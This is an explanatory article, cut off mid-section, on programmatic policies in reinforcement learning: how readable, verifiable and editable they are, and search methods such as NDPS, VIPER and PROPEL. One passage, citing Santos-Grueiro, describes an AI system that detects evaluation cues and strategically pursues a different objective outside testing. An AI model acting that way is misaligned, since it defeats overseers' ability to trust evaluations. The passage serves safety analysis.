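# Programs in place of neural policies: how inspectable are agents that act through code?

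## What a programmatic policy is and what inspection should give

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot arm, a video game player or a scheduler of factory jobs. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has observed. For about a decade, researchers have mostly used neural networks as policies. A *neural policy* is stored as a long list of numbers, the network's weights, which training has adjusted until the agent behaves well. A *programmatic policy* is a program written in a language that people can read. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) set out a framework for learning such programs and argued that they would be easier to interpret than networks and could be checked by computer. Whether a program is a good replacement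 for a network depends on how far it delivers these benefits and how much performance is lost.

### One small task, two forms of policy

CartPole, a standard practice problem, is small enough to describe in full. A cart slides along a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent has to keep the pole from falling over. At every time step the agent gets four readings: the cart's position x, its velocity ẋ, the pole's angle θ from the vertical, and that angle's rate of change θ̇. Its two actions are to push the cart left or right. In the version that Verma and colleagues used, an attempt (an *episode*) ends when the pole tips more than 15 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 200 steps have passed.

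Each step brings a *reward*, a number that scores how things are going. In CartPole it is simply +1 for every step, so a longer episode is a better one. *Reinforcement learning* is the search for a policy that collects as much reward as possible, by trial and error, without anyone supplying the right actions. In symbols, a policy π maps the history of observations and actions so far to the next action, and the quantity to maximise is the expected total

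R(π) = E[ Σ γⁱ Rᵢ ],

where Rᵢ is the reward at step i and γ, a constant between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When the policy is a network, a standard algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO): it runs the current network for a while, shifts the weights so that actions which turned out better than expected become more likely, and limits how far any one update can move the policy.

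*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) uses a CartPole network of ordinary size. Four inputs feed a layer of 64 units, which feeds a second layer of 64, which feeds two outputs, one for each action. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. Units in the two middle layers also squash the sum into a fixed range. The agent takes the action with the larger output. The network has 4,610 weights and constants in total, and after ordinary training no single one stands for "the pole is falling".

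Here is a policy for the same task as a program, with numbers that also come from Kundu's study:

```
def policy(x, x_dot, theta, theta_dot):
    s = 1.0*x + 1.7*x_dot + 19*theta + 3.5*theta_dot
    if s > 0:
        return RIGHT
    return LEFT
```

Kundu had asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to fill in the weights of a CartPole network directly, with no training. The model put this rule into the network using six of the 4,610 numbers, four for the multipliers and two to carry the result through to the output, and set the rest to zero. That network computes the same thing as the five lines of code. A neural policy is therefore hard to read because nothing in training favors using only six numbers when 4,610 are available, and not because it is a network in itself.

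With the program, a reader can work out an action on paper. Suppose the cart stands still at the centre, and the pole leans 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) to the right but is swinging back at 0.4 radians per second. Then s = 19 × 0.05 − 3.5 × 0.4 = −0.45, and the push goes left. Had the pole been swinging back at less than about 0.27 radians per second, the push would have gone right. Understanding *why* the rule works takes some physics, though. Its first term looks backwards, since a cart to the right of the centre counts in favour of pushing it further right. (The push tips the pole to the left, and the cart can then follow the pole back to the middle.)

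Verma and colleagues print an even shorter CartPole program, which their search method found. It adds up the cart's recent positions, subtracts the pole's latest angular velocity, and pushes left if the result is positive and right otherwise. It ignores two of the four readings and contradicts the rule above about the cart's position, which here counts toward pushing left. Two trained networks could disagree in this way, and nobody would notice by reading their weights.

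### Why unreadable policies worry people

An engineer who cannot read a policy can still test it by running it many times, but tests find faults only in the situations they cover. If the program above had an extra line that reversed the push whenever the cart was more than 2 units from the centre, episodes that stayed near the middle would never trigger it, and their scores would be the same with or without it. Someone reading the code could see the line, whereas in a network the same exception could be a slight difference spread over thousands of weights.

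*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes the problem with language models in mind. Any evaluation observes a finite set of interactions. If two hypotheses about a system's aims, such as two different reward functions, would produce the same distribution of test results, then no analysis of those results can distinguish them, even if they lead to very different behaviour elsewhere. The problem is worse when the system can detect a signal that correlates with being evaluated, because its behaviour can then depend on that signal. This dependence may be mere brittleness, or it may be strategic, with the system serving one objective under test and another outside it. Safety researchers worry most about the strategic case, which looks the same as brittleness within the tests.

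Santos-Grueiro's argument leaves tests useful for exposing concrete failures and bounding behaviour under the conditions they cover. But telling the hypotheses apart requires information beyond inputs and outputs, and a readable policy is one source of it. The argument also assumes that the policy is expressive enough to contain such conditional behaviour. A large network is, but a five-line program could contain very little of it, and any it did contain would have to be in one of those lines.

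Neural networks are partly readable, though far less so than a five-line program. Interpretability researchers record a network's internal activity, trace how one part influences another, and have recently begun to give raw weights to a language model and ask it what they do. Kundu tried this on small networks. The language model could often identify the inputs a network depended on, but it mostly guessed when asked what data the network had learned from.

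### What "inspectable" can mean

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes some programmatic policies as interpretable and verifiable and another as interpretable and editable. These are different properties, and people who praise programs as "inspectable" may mean any of them.

Researchers who call a policy interpretable most often mean that a person can read it and predict what it will do. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) uses a common definition of interpretability, a human's ability to understand, explain and predict a policy's behaviour. The ability to predict is called *simulatability*, and the sum on paper above is an example of it. A policy's length matters as much as its language. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, point out that decision trees extracted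 from networks are explicit and executable but often still too large for anyone to follow. They ask that a policy be compact enough to read and simulate.

*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) gives an example of such reading outside a toy problem. Its policies choose among rules of thumb for deciding which job to process next. One branch computes a weighted sum of features of the current workload and, if the sum is positive, picks the rule that favours the job with the most work remaining. The weights make the branch more likely to pick that rule when many operations are available, and less likely when their durations vary a lot. A planner who dislikes a decision can trace the branch that produced it and see which features led to it.

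A second meaning is *verification*, which needs no human reader. It is a mathematical proof, usually done by computer, that a policy has a stated property for every allowed input, whereas a test checks one input at a time. For example, we can prove that the five-line CartPole rule pushes right whenever the cart is at rest in the centre and the pole leans right and is not swinging back. In these situations x and ẋ are zero, θ is positive and θ̇ is at least zero, so s is positive and the push goes right. This proof covers infinitely many situations, but it does not show that the pole stays up, which would take a model of the cart's physics and an argument over many steps.

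Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, sort the field partly by whether guarantees cover single steps or many steps. They also separate formal proofs from probabilistic guarantees, which allow some chance of error. They consider the lack of rigorous guarantees for neural policies still a major barrier to deployment.

Engineers often want inspection only to help them find the part responsible for some behaviour and change it without disturbing the rest. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) includes a CartPole policy in Python with a correction for a pole that is tilted and still falling outward. The tilt threshold is a constant named `angle_limit`, set to 0.15 radians. An engineer who wants the correction to take over earlier can start by changing that number. An ordinary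 trained network has no such number, and the usual remedy, more training, can alter its behaviour in any situation.

A policy written as code can still be hard to edit cleanly. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) recalls how hand-written rule systems used to decay. A new rule would fix one case and break another, someone would patch the second case, and before long nobody dared delete anything. Weng argues that an 80-line policy in which every line affects every other can be harder to maintain than a tidy 500-line one.

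A program often has some of these properties without the others. A tree with ten thousand branches may be easy for a computer to check but too large for a person to understand. A ten-line robot program that calls a function named `find_cup` may be easy to read and edit, but if a neural network does the finding, any proof about the program has to assume that the network's answers are correct. Much depends on the programming language, as *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) notes, because designers can choose one whose programs are easier to understand and verify.

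### Who writes the program, and when

How far any of this helps depends on where the program comes from and whether it ever stops changing.

The oldest of the arrangements that matter here is a *frozen program found by search*. An algorithm tries out many programs, usually in a small domain-specific language made for one kind of task, and keeps the best. Verma and colleagues first train a neural policy and use it as an *oracle*, a model to imitate: their search looks for a program whose outputs lie as close as possible to the network's. The oracle guides the search and then drops out. Other searches need no network at any stage. Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, breed short lists of if-then rules by mutation and crossover, with a penalty for complexity. To act, the agent goes down the list and takes the action of the first rule whose conditions all hold, or a default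 action if none does. In both cases the finished policy contains no neural network. (Frozen does not mean blind. The program takes in fresh readings at every step and reacts to them; only its text has stopped changing.)

Since about 2023, language models have been an alternative to search algorithms for producing programmatic policies. The result is a *frozen program written by a language model*. The model drafts a policy, runs it, studies the scores, logs or video, and revises. Weng had OpenAI's coding agent Codex do this for Atari games and simulated walking robots, on the condition that it train no neural network. The finished program runs without the model. A reader can inspect every line, but not whatever led the model to write it, which stays in the model's weights. Many robot programs also call a separate neural network to find objects in camera images, and that network is still needed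 when the program runs.

With a *model in the loop*, a language model keeps writing code while the agent acts. Fu, Yu and colleagues, in *CaP-X*, study agents that control robots by writing and running programs that combine ready-made functions for perception and control. A neural network stays at the centre of the policy, since the language model writes each new piece of code based on the result of the last. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, advocate code as the medium in which agents reason and act, and value it for being inspectable. But they are firm that raw perception and the model's internal reasoning are not code, although code can record and act on some of what these produce.

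*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot told to put a moka pot on the stove. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a neural policy that turns camera images and an instruction in words into arm movements, with no program in between. An inspector can examine only its weights. If a language model instead picks one skill at a time from a menu, first "pick up pot" and then "place on stove", the inspector can read a transcript of choices already made. A program sets out the choices beforehand: find the pot in the image, estimate its position, grasp the handle, lift, move over the burner, lower, release. The inspector can read it before the arm moves, and if the instruction changes to the left burner, the program may need only a new target.

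An agent with a model in the loop falls between the transcript and the program. Each piece of code it runs is a program, so a person or a checker can examine it before it executes, but they cannot examine the next piece until the model has written it.

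## Choosing the language, the inputs and the primitives

Before searching for a program or asking a language model to write one, someone must choose which inputs the program receives, what kinds of statement it may contain, and which ready-made functions, or *primitives*, it may call. Designers mostly make these choices by hand, and the choices determine much of what a reader can later learn from the code.

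### A language for driving a racing car

A *grammar* is a set of rewriting rules that generates all the legal programs of a language and no others. Verma and colleagues wrote one for TORCS, a car-racing simulator. With the notation slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```
E ::= C  |  if B then E else E
B ::= c0 + c1*peek(h1, -1) + ... + ck*peek(hm, -1) > 0
      |  B and B  |  B or B
C ::= c1*P + c2*I + c3*D
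P ::= peek(target - h, -1)
I ::= fold(+, target - h)
D ::= peek(h, -2) - peek(h, -1)
```

A vertical bar means "or". A program starts as E, and each capital letter is replaced with an option from the right-hand side of its rule until none remain. E can become C, which gives a program without conditions, or an if-then-else containing two more Es, each of which can branch again. The letter h stands for the history of one sensor's readings. `peek(h, -1)` is the latest reading and `peek(h, -2)` the one before it, while `fold(+, ...)` adds up a stretch of history, here the last five readings. The lower-case c's are numbers that the search has to find.

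C is a *PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller*, a standard method in control engineering. In a cruise control set to 100 km/h, for example, the error is the target speed minus the current speed. The proportional term gives more gas the larger the error is. The integral term adds up past errors, so a small but persistent shortfall, as on a long hill, gradually brings more gas. The derivative term responds to how fast the measured speed is changing, and reduces the gas when the car is already speeding up quickly. Three constants set how much each term counts.

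Verma and colleagues also define a broader language, with constants, variables, arithmetic, `peek` and `fold` in any combination. The rules above narrow it to policies that switch between PID controllers. Verma and colleagues call such a restriction a *sketch*. The engineer fixes the general shape of the program, and a search procedure fills in which sensors to use, when to switch and all the numbers. Without the sketch, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish a lap on either of their two tracks. The broader language contains every program that the sketch allows, so it does include good programs, but the search didn't find them.

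### Running the program by hand

For a track called Aalborg, the harder of the two, their method found this program for the gas pedal, by a search that imitates a trained network:

```
if (0.001 - peek(TrackPos, -1) > 0) and (0.001 + peek(TrackPos, -1) > 0)
then 3.97 * peek(0.44 - RPM, -1)
     + 0.01 * fold(+, 0.44 - RPM)
     + 48.79 * (peek(RPM, -2) - peek(RPM, -1))
else 3.97 * peek(0.40 - RPM, -1)
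     + 0.01 * fold(+, 0.40 - RPM)
     + 48.79 * (peek(RPM, -2) - peek(RPM, -1))
```

To understand the program, a reader needs to know what the sensors measure. TrackPos is the car's distance from the centre line, which is 0 on the line and above 1 or below −1 when the car is off the track, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2018). RPM is engine speed. The output controls a pedal that runs from 0 (no gas) to 1 (full gas), according to the simulator's competition manual, *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (2013), and the simulator clips values outside that range.

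Suppose the last five engine readings were all 0.40 and the car is within 0.001 of the centre line. The target is 0.44, so the error is 0.04. The proportional term is 3.97 × 0.04 = 0.1588, the integral term is 0.01 × 5 × 0.04 = 0.002, and the derivative term is zero because the readings are not changing. The total is about 0.161, so the pedal goes about a sixth of the way down. With the same readings anywhere else on the track, the target is 0.40, every term is zero, and the car gets no gas.

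If the latest reading is 0.41 instead and the car is still in the centre, the first two terms barely shrink, to 0.119 and 0.002, but the derivative term becomes −0.488. The total is then negative, so the program releases the gas pedal completely. A rise of just over 0.003 from one reading to the next is enough to cause this. The effect is easy to miss when you first read the program, because it depends on 48.79 being so much larger than the other constants.

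The targets are misleading too. Away from the centre line the engine does not settle at 0.40, where the program gives no gas at all. If the car needs the pedal at 0.2 to hold its speed, the formula supplies that only when engine speed has dropped to about 0.35. (A classical integral term would close this gap over time, but one that covers five readings cannot.)

The 0.001 in the condition is 5 millimetres on a track 10 metres wide. A racing car will spend very little time in a strip that narrow, so the `else` branch controls the car nearly all the time. Verma and colleagues' comparison suggests that branching matters only a little. When they left if-then-else out of the sketch, the best program took 2:45 for a lap of Aalborg, against 2:39 with it, and on the easier track the difference was 0.04 seconds.

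The program's omissions are at least as informative as what it includes. It uses only two of the 29 available sensors. The accompanying steering program has no conditions and uses only TrackPos. Neither program uses TORCS's 19 range finders, which measure the distance to the edge of the track up to 200 metres away. A reader can therefore conclude without a test drive that the policy doesn't respond to a bend until the car has begun to drift off the centre line.

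But a reader can't fully interpret the program from its code alone. The manual gives engine speed in revolutions per minute, so 0.40 must be a rescaled value, and the code doesn't include the scale.

### Loops, modes and ordinary Python

The racing program starts from the top at every time step and cannot loop. Many tasks consist of doing the same thing again and again, and for these Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, used Karel, originally a teaching language. A Karel robot moves around a grid of cells that contains walls and markers. It has five actions (move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker, pick one up) and a handful of yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether the cell in front is clear. Programs combine these with `if`, `while` and `repeat`. A program for climbing stairs to a marker could look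 like this:

```
def run():
    while noMarkersPresent():
        turnLeft()
        move()
        turnRight()
        move()
```

The program works for a staircase of any length, and a person who has never programmed could probably follow it. It also solves a problem that is not obvious from the code. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* points out that the robot's perceptions can be identical on the way up and on the way down, so a rule that uses only the current perceptions cannot always choose correctly. The loop solves this because the robot's place in it serves as a memory.

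Trivedi and colleagues compared their Karel programs with decision trees, which have no loops. On a stair-climbing task with a top score of 1, the trees averaged 0.02 and the programs 1.00. The researchers attribute the gap to the missing loops, which are surely part of the explanation, but the inputs matter too. In *Common Benchmarks*, a small ordinary network also scored 1.00 once it received the robot's last action along with the perceptions, so a language that looks too weak may only lack one input.

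Karel has no variables, so a program can store a number or a list of the cells it has visited only by using markers on the floor. This keeps programs easy to follow but rules out many algorithms.

Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, put the memory out in the open. Their policies are *state machines*. At any moment the agent is in one of a few *modes*, each with its own action and its own conditions for switching to another mode. In their main example a car stands between two parked cars and has to get out into the next lane. The policy that their method found fits in a small table:

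| Mode | Velocity | Steering | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 (forward) | 0.35 (left) | to mode 2 when the gap in front is at most 0.31; to mode 3 when x is at most −1.13 |
| 2 | −2.0 (backward) | −0.09 (right) | to mode 1 when the gap behind is at most 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.6 (forward) | −0.35 (right) | stops when the car's angle is at most 1.58 radians |

The car pulls forward and left until it is close to the car in front, backs up until it is close to the car behind, and repeats this until it has moved far enough sideways (x is its sideways position). It then straightens up to 1.58 radians, or about 90 degrees, which here means parallel to the lane. The table doesn't give the number of repetitions because it depends on the size of the gap. Inala and colleagues made the car turn harder and drive closer to its neighbours by changing only three numbers, the steering in mode 1 and the two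 gap thresholds.

State machines stay this clear only while they are small. Four modes allow 12 possible switches between modes, and so 4,096 possible sets of switches, even before counting the choice of thresholds. Eight modes allow 56 switches and about 7 × 10¹⁶ sets. All of Inala and colleagues' test problems needed four modes or fewer, and they state that they did not target problems that need large machines. Their modes are also very simple, each using either a constant action or one proportional to a sensor reading.

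Lin, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Program Machine Policy*, tried to combine the strengths of both by making each mode a whole Karel program. Karel policies had until then been shorter than 120 tokens (words and symbols of code) and had handled tasks of under 400 steps. A handful of these modes can cover much longer tasks. However, a trained network chooses which mode comes next. Lin and colleagues extract a diagram of the switching from that network afterwards, but the choice between modes still isn't readable in the way the programs are.

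Ordinary Python can express any of this and much more. *Common Benchmarks* includes a maze with wide corridors, where the usual strategy of following the right-hand wall fails. The researchers searched for a policy by having a language model repeatedly rewrite a Python program, keeping the versions that scored well. After 21 rounds, it had produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that works outward from the start, keeping a queue of cells still to explore and a record of those already seen. Karel cannot express this algorithm because it has nowhere to store the queue.

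In the task as the paper describes it, the agent can sense only the cells around it. The printed program, however, fetches the full map of walls and the goal's position from the simulator, works out the entire route and returns it as a list of moves. The model's prompt included instructions for fetching both. No Karel program could do this, because no Karel perception returns a map. The grammar of a small language limits what information a policy can access, whereas in Python a reader has to check every call. The program also has a mistake in the line that should record the starting cell as seen, which stores the cell's row and column as two separate numbers. The mistake is harmless, but a reader needs to know Python fairly well to notice it and be sure it does no harm.

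### When a good program is certain to exist

Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, asked how a designer could know in advance that a language is rich enough. They studied an idealised grid world, a square divided into polygonal regions that each allow movement only in certain directions. The agent knows the map, nothing is random, and the aim is to reach a target region in as few moves as possible.

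The simplest language for this assigns one action to each region. This is enough on a map where the agent has to spiral inward. On another map, the shortest path crosses the same triangle twice, first going right and then left, so the language contains no good program for a search to find.

Their own language consists of loops that run until the agent reaches a given edge. Each instruction in a loop names a line segment the agent may be on and the segment to head for next. It also gives a preferred end to aim at and fallbacks if that segment is out of reach. The program for the spiral lists the four diagonals the agent crosses on each round and cycles through them until it can reach the centre. As with the parked car, the program does not need to specify the number of rounds.

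Shabadi and colleagues prove that this language always contains an optimal program if the target can be reached at all, and that its size grows at most with the fourth power of the number of regions. The counting is simple once the geometry is done. A map with n regions has at most n² edges, the program needs at most one loop per edge, and the m-th loop has at most 12m instructions, so the total is at most

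12 × (1 + 2 + … + n²) = 6n²(n² + 1).

For the five regions of the spiral, the theorem's limit is 3,900 instructions, while the actual program uses moves from only four segments. The theorem rules out exponential growth, which makes such programs easier to store or check, but a program near the limit would still be hard to read. The result also depends heavily on the setting. In three dimensions, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the target is reachable. Shabadi and colleagues leave open whether much shorter programs could come close to the optimum.

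### What lies beneath the program

In all these examples, a simulator supplies the inputs ready-made. Verma and colleagues note that they tested only symbolic inputs (named quantities such as engine speed) and that perception could bring new difficulties. A kitchen robot, for example, starts from a camera image. Its program may contain the line `if is_upright(cup)`, which requires something to turn several hundred thousand pixels into a yes or a no.

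In CaP-X, the robot-programming framework of Fu and colleagues, the primitives rely largely on neural networks. One primitive passes a phrase such as "red cube" to SAM3, a network that marks the matching pixels. Another uses Molmo 2, a vision-language model that points to requested objects. Ordinary geometry code can then turn the marked pixels into a position, and a motion planner works out how to get the arm there without hitting anything. The planner is long, but it is conventional software that people can inspect, unlike the networks. Readers can therefore understand a condition such as "if the cup is upright" only as well as they understand the detector behind it. If SAM3 marks a vase when given the word "cup", every later line will run correctly on the wrong object, and nobody will find the fault by reading the program.

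Fu and colleagues ran the same high-level primitives in two versions, one with real perception from camera images and one in which the simulator supplied the true positions of all objects. Average success was higher with the true positions, and since the set-ups otherwise match, the gap shows how much relying on perception lowers success.

The household robot in *MobiAgent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a more extreme case. It carries out a task as a series of small steps, with a short fixed rule for what happens after each one. If the step is complete, the robot goes on to the next; if there was an error, it makes a new plan; if the step is incomplete, it tries again up to a set number of times and then makes a new plan. Anyone can check this rule in a minute, and even prove that the robot will not retry the same step forever. But a vision-language model classifies steps as complete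 or not from the camera frames, and other networks move the robot. On a set of simulated household tasks, success rose from 18.75% to 27.5% between the first and third rounds of retraining, which targeted the movement networks and left the readable rule unchanged.

### Spotting a bad choice

A low score does not prove that a language is too weak, because the search may have missed a good program. On a Karel task called Harvester, where the robot has to collect a marker from every cell, Trivedi and colleagues' programs averaged only 0.45, against 0.90 for a neural policy that saw the whole grid. Yet they wrote a good Karel program for Harvester by hand. It was harder for their system to find because it is longer and more intricate than most of the programs the system had trained on. A good racing program also exists but is harder to find without a sketch. The language with one action per region,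 however, can be shown to lack the solution.

A sensible way to test a language is to try to write a good program in it by hand, and Fu and colleagues did this as part of their benchmark. Seven of them, all with at least two years' experience of programming robots, wrote scripts using exactly the same primitives as the language models and debugged them until the average success rate was 88.5%. This shows that the primitives are good enough for the tasks, so when a model does much worse with them, the problem is probably its code.

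Primitives can also be too powerful, leaving almost none of the policy's logic in the program itself. Fu and colleagues recall that some early code-as-policy systems had functions like `stack_objs_in_order()`, which can reduce a stacking program to one line. That line is easy to read, but it doesn't show how the robot finds the objects or where it grips them. High scores, which fall once such helpers are removed, then reflect the work of the person who wrote the function more than the quality of the policy. Big primitives also limit what a program can do. With smaller ones, models wrote programs that tried a second way of finding an object when the first failed, which the fixed high-level functions did not allow.

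Some researchers prefer not to fix the vocabulary in advance. RoboScribe, presented at the programming conference SPLASH in 2025, starts with a coarse description of the robot's situation and actions, then refines it using recordings of the task until the system can generate a working program. Designers then don't have to guess which conditions and actions the program will need, but somebody still has to work out what the derived ones mean.

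## Finding a program by search and imitation

Once a designer has chosen a language, the next job is to find a good program in it. *Scheduling That Speaks* writes this as two problems, one inside the other:

max over T [ max over W of E[G] ],

where T is the program's structure (its conditions and actions and how they nest), W is the set of constants in it, and G is the total reward. The inner problem makes the outer one expensive, because a good structure with bad constants looks like a bad structure.

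Neural policies are easier to improve step by step than programs. A slight change to one weight changes the network's behaviour slightly, so a training algorithm can calculate which small changes to all the weights would raise the reward. A program's structure can't be changed gradually. If you replace `noMarkersPresent` with `markersPresent` in the Karel stair-climbing program, the loop never starts and the robot stays at the foot of the stairs. If you flip the `>` in the five-line CartPole rule, every push goes the wrong way. A search can therefore be one symbol away from an excellent program without the reward showing it.

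### Copying a network

Verma and colleagues dealt with this by giving the search an easier target. The reward for a lap adds up the results of many decisions and doesn't show which of them were bad. A trained network, by contrast, can supply an answer to copy for each decision. Their method, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), works as follows:

1. Train a neural policy, the oracle, by ordinary reinforcement learning. Let it drive a lap, and record the sensor readings and its actions.
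2. Build a pool of programs that imitate those actions, run each one on the track, and start from the one that earns the most reward.
3. Let the current program drive a lap. For each situation it gets into, ask the oracle what it would do there, and add the answer to the records.
4. Turn the current program into *templates*: replace its constants with blanks, cut out some of its parts, and regrow them by the rules of the sketch, trying shorter versions first.
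5. Fill in the blanks so that each template imitates the oracle as closely as possible, and keep the closest program.
6. Run that program. If it earns more reward than the last one, go back to step 3. Otherwise stop and return the last one.

"Closest" in step 5 means the smallest value of

d = Σ ‖e(h) − e_N(h)‖,

where e(h) is the program's action in situation h, e_N(h) is the oracle's, and the sum covers all the recorded situations.

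Step 3 turned out to be essential. The oracle drives well, so a recording of its lap contains no examples of how to recover when the car is about to hit a wall. A program that imitates it imperfectly will get into such situations and have no example to follow. When Verma and colleagues left this step out, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish a lap on either track, the same result as leaving out the sketch. When they searched without an oracle, they found a program that took about twice as long per lap on the easier track as the one from the full method, and none that could finish a lap on the harder track.

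The method has weak points that have little to do with the language. Verma and colleagues report that it is quite sensitive to the starting program, which is why step 2 tests a whole pool. Filling in the blanks is another. For racing they used Bayesian optimization, which tries some constants, estimates from the results how the distance depends on them, and uses the estimate to choose what to try next. For CartPole they also tried a logic solver, which looks for constants that make the program match the oracle in as many recorded situations as possible. The solver's program averaged 183 steps out of 200 and the Bayesian one only 143, against 198 for the oracle. A low score can thus come from badly fitted constants. (The solver worked well because CartPole has only two actions. It didn't scale to the continuous steering and gas of the racing task.)

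### Which mistakes matter

NDPS gives every disagreement with the oracle equal weight, wherever it occurs. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, argued that this is wasteful. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The oracle walks left, turns down a side exit just before the end, and collects a reward of T. Walking to the right-hand end earns almost as much, T − α, where α is less than 1. A policy that always goes left agrees with the oracle in every cell but one, but it misses the exit and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right earns nearly the full reward despite disagreeing with the oracle almost everywhere. Counting disagreements would therefore rank the first policy far above the second.

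Their method, VIPER, imitates an oracle with a decision tree and gives more weight to situations in which a mistake is costly. It needs two quantities that many reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate. V(s) is the total reward to expect from situation s if the oracle acts from then on, and Q(s, a) is the total if the agent first takes action a and the oracle then takes over. The weight of a situation is

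w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a),

that is, what the worst possible action would cost. Suppose 100 steps of a CartPole episode remain. If the pole is upright, the oracle can correct a single wrong push, so V and both values of Q are about 100 and the weight is near zero. If the pole is about to pass 15 degrees, a wrong push may end the episode two steps later, and the weight is 98.

In each round, VIPER runs the latest tree, labels every situation it reaches with the oracle's action, and adds the labeled situations to the data, much like step 3 of NDPS. It then samples a training set from the data in proportion to the situations' weights and fits a new tree with a standard algorithm. After the last round, it returns the tree that performed best. If the oracle provides action probabilities but no Q, VIPER uses the logarithms of those probabilities in place of Q.

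The weighting makes the trees much smaller. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and actions) for a perfect score, while the same procedure without weights needed 7,967. The oracle here worked from screen images, while the tree received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. A program can therefore use different inputs from the network it copies. The trees' small size helped Bastani and colleagues prove properties of them.

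The weight is only an approximation, because it measures how much reward the worst action would lose, rather than how much the tree's actual action loses. In the corridor, any impossible move by definition ends the episode with no reward, so almost every cell gets the same weight T and the weighting would still favour "always go left". Bastani and colleagues prove a performance guarantee for a related algorithm, but the proof requires a kind of loss function that decision trees do not have, so it does not cover VIPER.

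VIPER's trees can also grow very large. For a simulated two-legged runner called half-cheetah, the tree scored nearly as well as the network (4,014 against 4,189), but it had 9,757 nodes, more than anyone is going to read. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best available trade-off between size and performance, so some of that size is avoidable.

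### When the oracle cannot be written as a program

Both methods assume that a program close to the oracle is a good program. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the policy language may not be able to express the oracle. The assumption can then fail badly. Suppose the language for the corridor contained only "always go left" and "always go right". Neither program can copy the oracle exactly, and the better one has almost nothing in common with it, so a search for the closest imitation would reject the better program.

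Something similar happens in practice. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that VIPER's trees perform poorly whenever a tree approximates the expert poorly. The trees' near-zero score on Karel stair-climbing fits this, since a tree has no loops. In *DiPRL*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) tested VIPER on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game. The oracle averaged 283 points, but VIPER's trees, limited to a depth of six, averaged 164. Programs of the same maximum depth that learned directly from reward reached 260, so good short programs exist for this task. The comparison is not quite even, because the conditions in those programs can combine all the readings in a weighted sum, while a standard decision tree tests one reading at a time.

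When a good oracle yields a bad program, an engineer can use the imitation error to narrow down the cause. If the program's actions often differ from the oracle's, even when longer programs are allowed, the language probably lacks something the oracle uses, such as memory or a particular input. If the actions rarely differ but the program scores badly, the few differences are probably in situations where mistakes lower the score a lot.

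NDPS is partly protected because it checks the reward after every round and stops if the reward falls. Its racing programs also differ considerably from the oracle. On the easier track, the oracle's steering varied more than four times as much as the program's. But within each round, NDPS judges programs only by how closely they match the oracle, and the oracle never changes.

### Moving the oracle along with the program

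*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) calls the performance lost in copying the *distillation gap*. Its method, PROPEL, tries to close this gap by giving the program a new oracle to imitate in every round, only slightly better than the program itself.

A round starts from the current program π and adds a neural correction f to its output:

h(s) = π(s) + λ f(s),

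where λ is a small constant. If the program outputs a steering angle of 0.20, the network outputs −0.5 and λ is 0.1, the car steers at 0.15. With the program held fixed, ordinary gradient training adjusts the network until the combination drives better. The combination then becomes the oracle, and a method such as NDPS or VIPER looks for a program that imitates it. That program starts the next round. At the end PROPEL discards the network and returns only the program.

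It is a bit like climbing a hill when you have to finish each stage on a marked path. You take a step straight uphill, leave the path, and then return to the nearest point on it. Mathematicians call the return a *projection*. Since h stays near a policy that the language can express, there is less in it that a program cannot copy. Verma, Le and colleagues also prove a limit on the average gap between PROPEL's programs and the best program in the language. After T rounds it is of the order

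σ√(1/T + ε) + β,

where σ measures the noise in the gradients, β their bias, and ε the error in the projections. The errors of successive rounds therefore do not pile up. The proof assumes that the cost function is convex, which roughly means that it has a single valley, and a real driving task need not satisfy this.

The experiments covered five racing tracks with 25 training runs on each. On the hardest track, the neural policy crashed in 92% of runs. NDPS and VIPER had the same crash rates as the network on all five tracks because each copied a fixed oracle, including its faults. PROPEL's crash rate on the hardest track was 16% with programs like those of NDPS and 36% with trees.

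Part of that gain comes from PROPEL's starting point, a simple hand-written controller that was very slow but never crashed. When Verma, Le and colleagues started it from trained networks instead, it too failed on several tracks. So PROPEL is a good way to improve a safe but mediocre program, if someone can write one. It also relies on adding two outputs together, which makes sense for steering angles but not for a choice between "turn left" and "pick up marker".

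### Searching a learned space of programs

Trivedi and colleagues designed LEAPS to work without an oracle or a starting program. They map programs to points in a continuous space and search that space, in the hope that nearby points represent programs that behave similarly.

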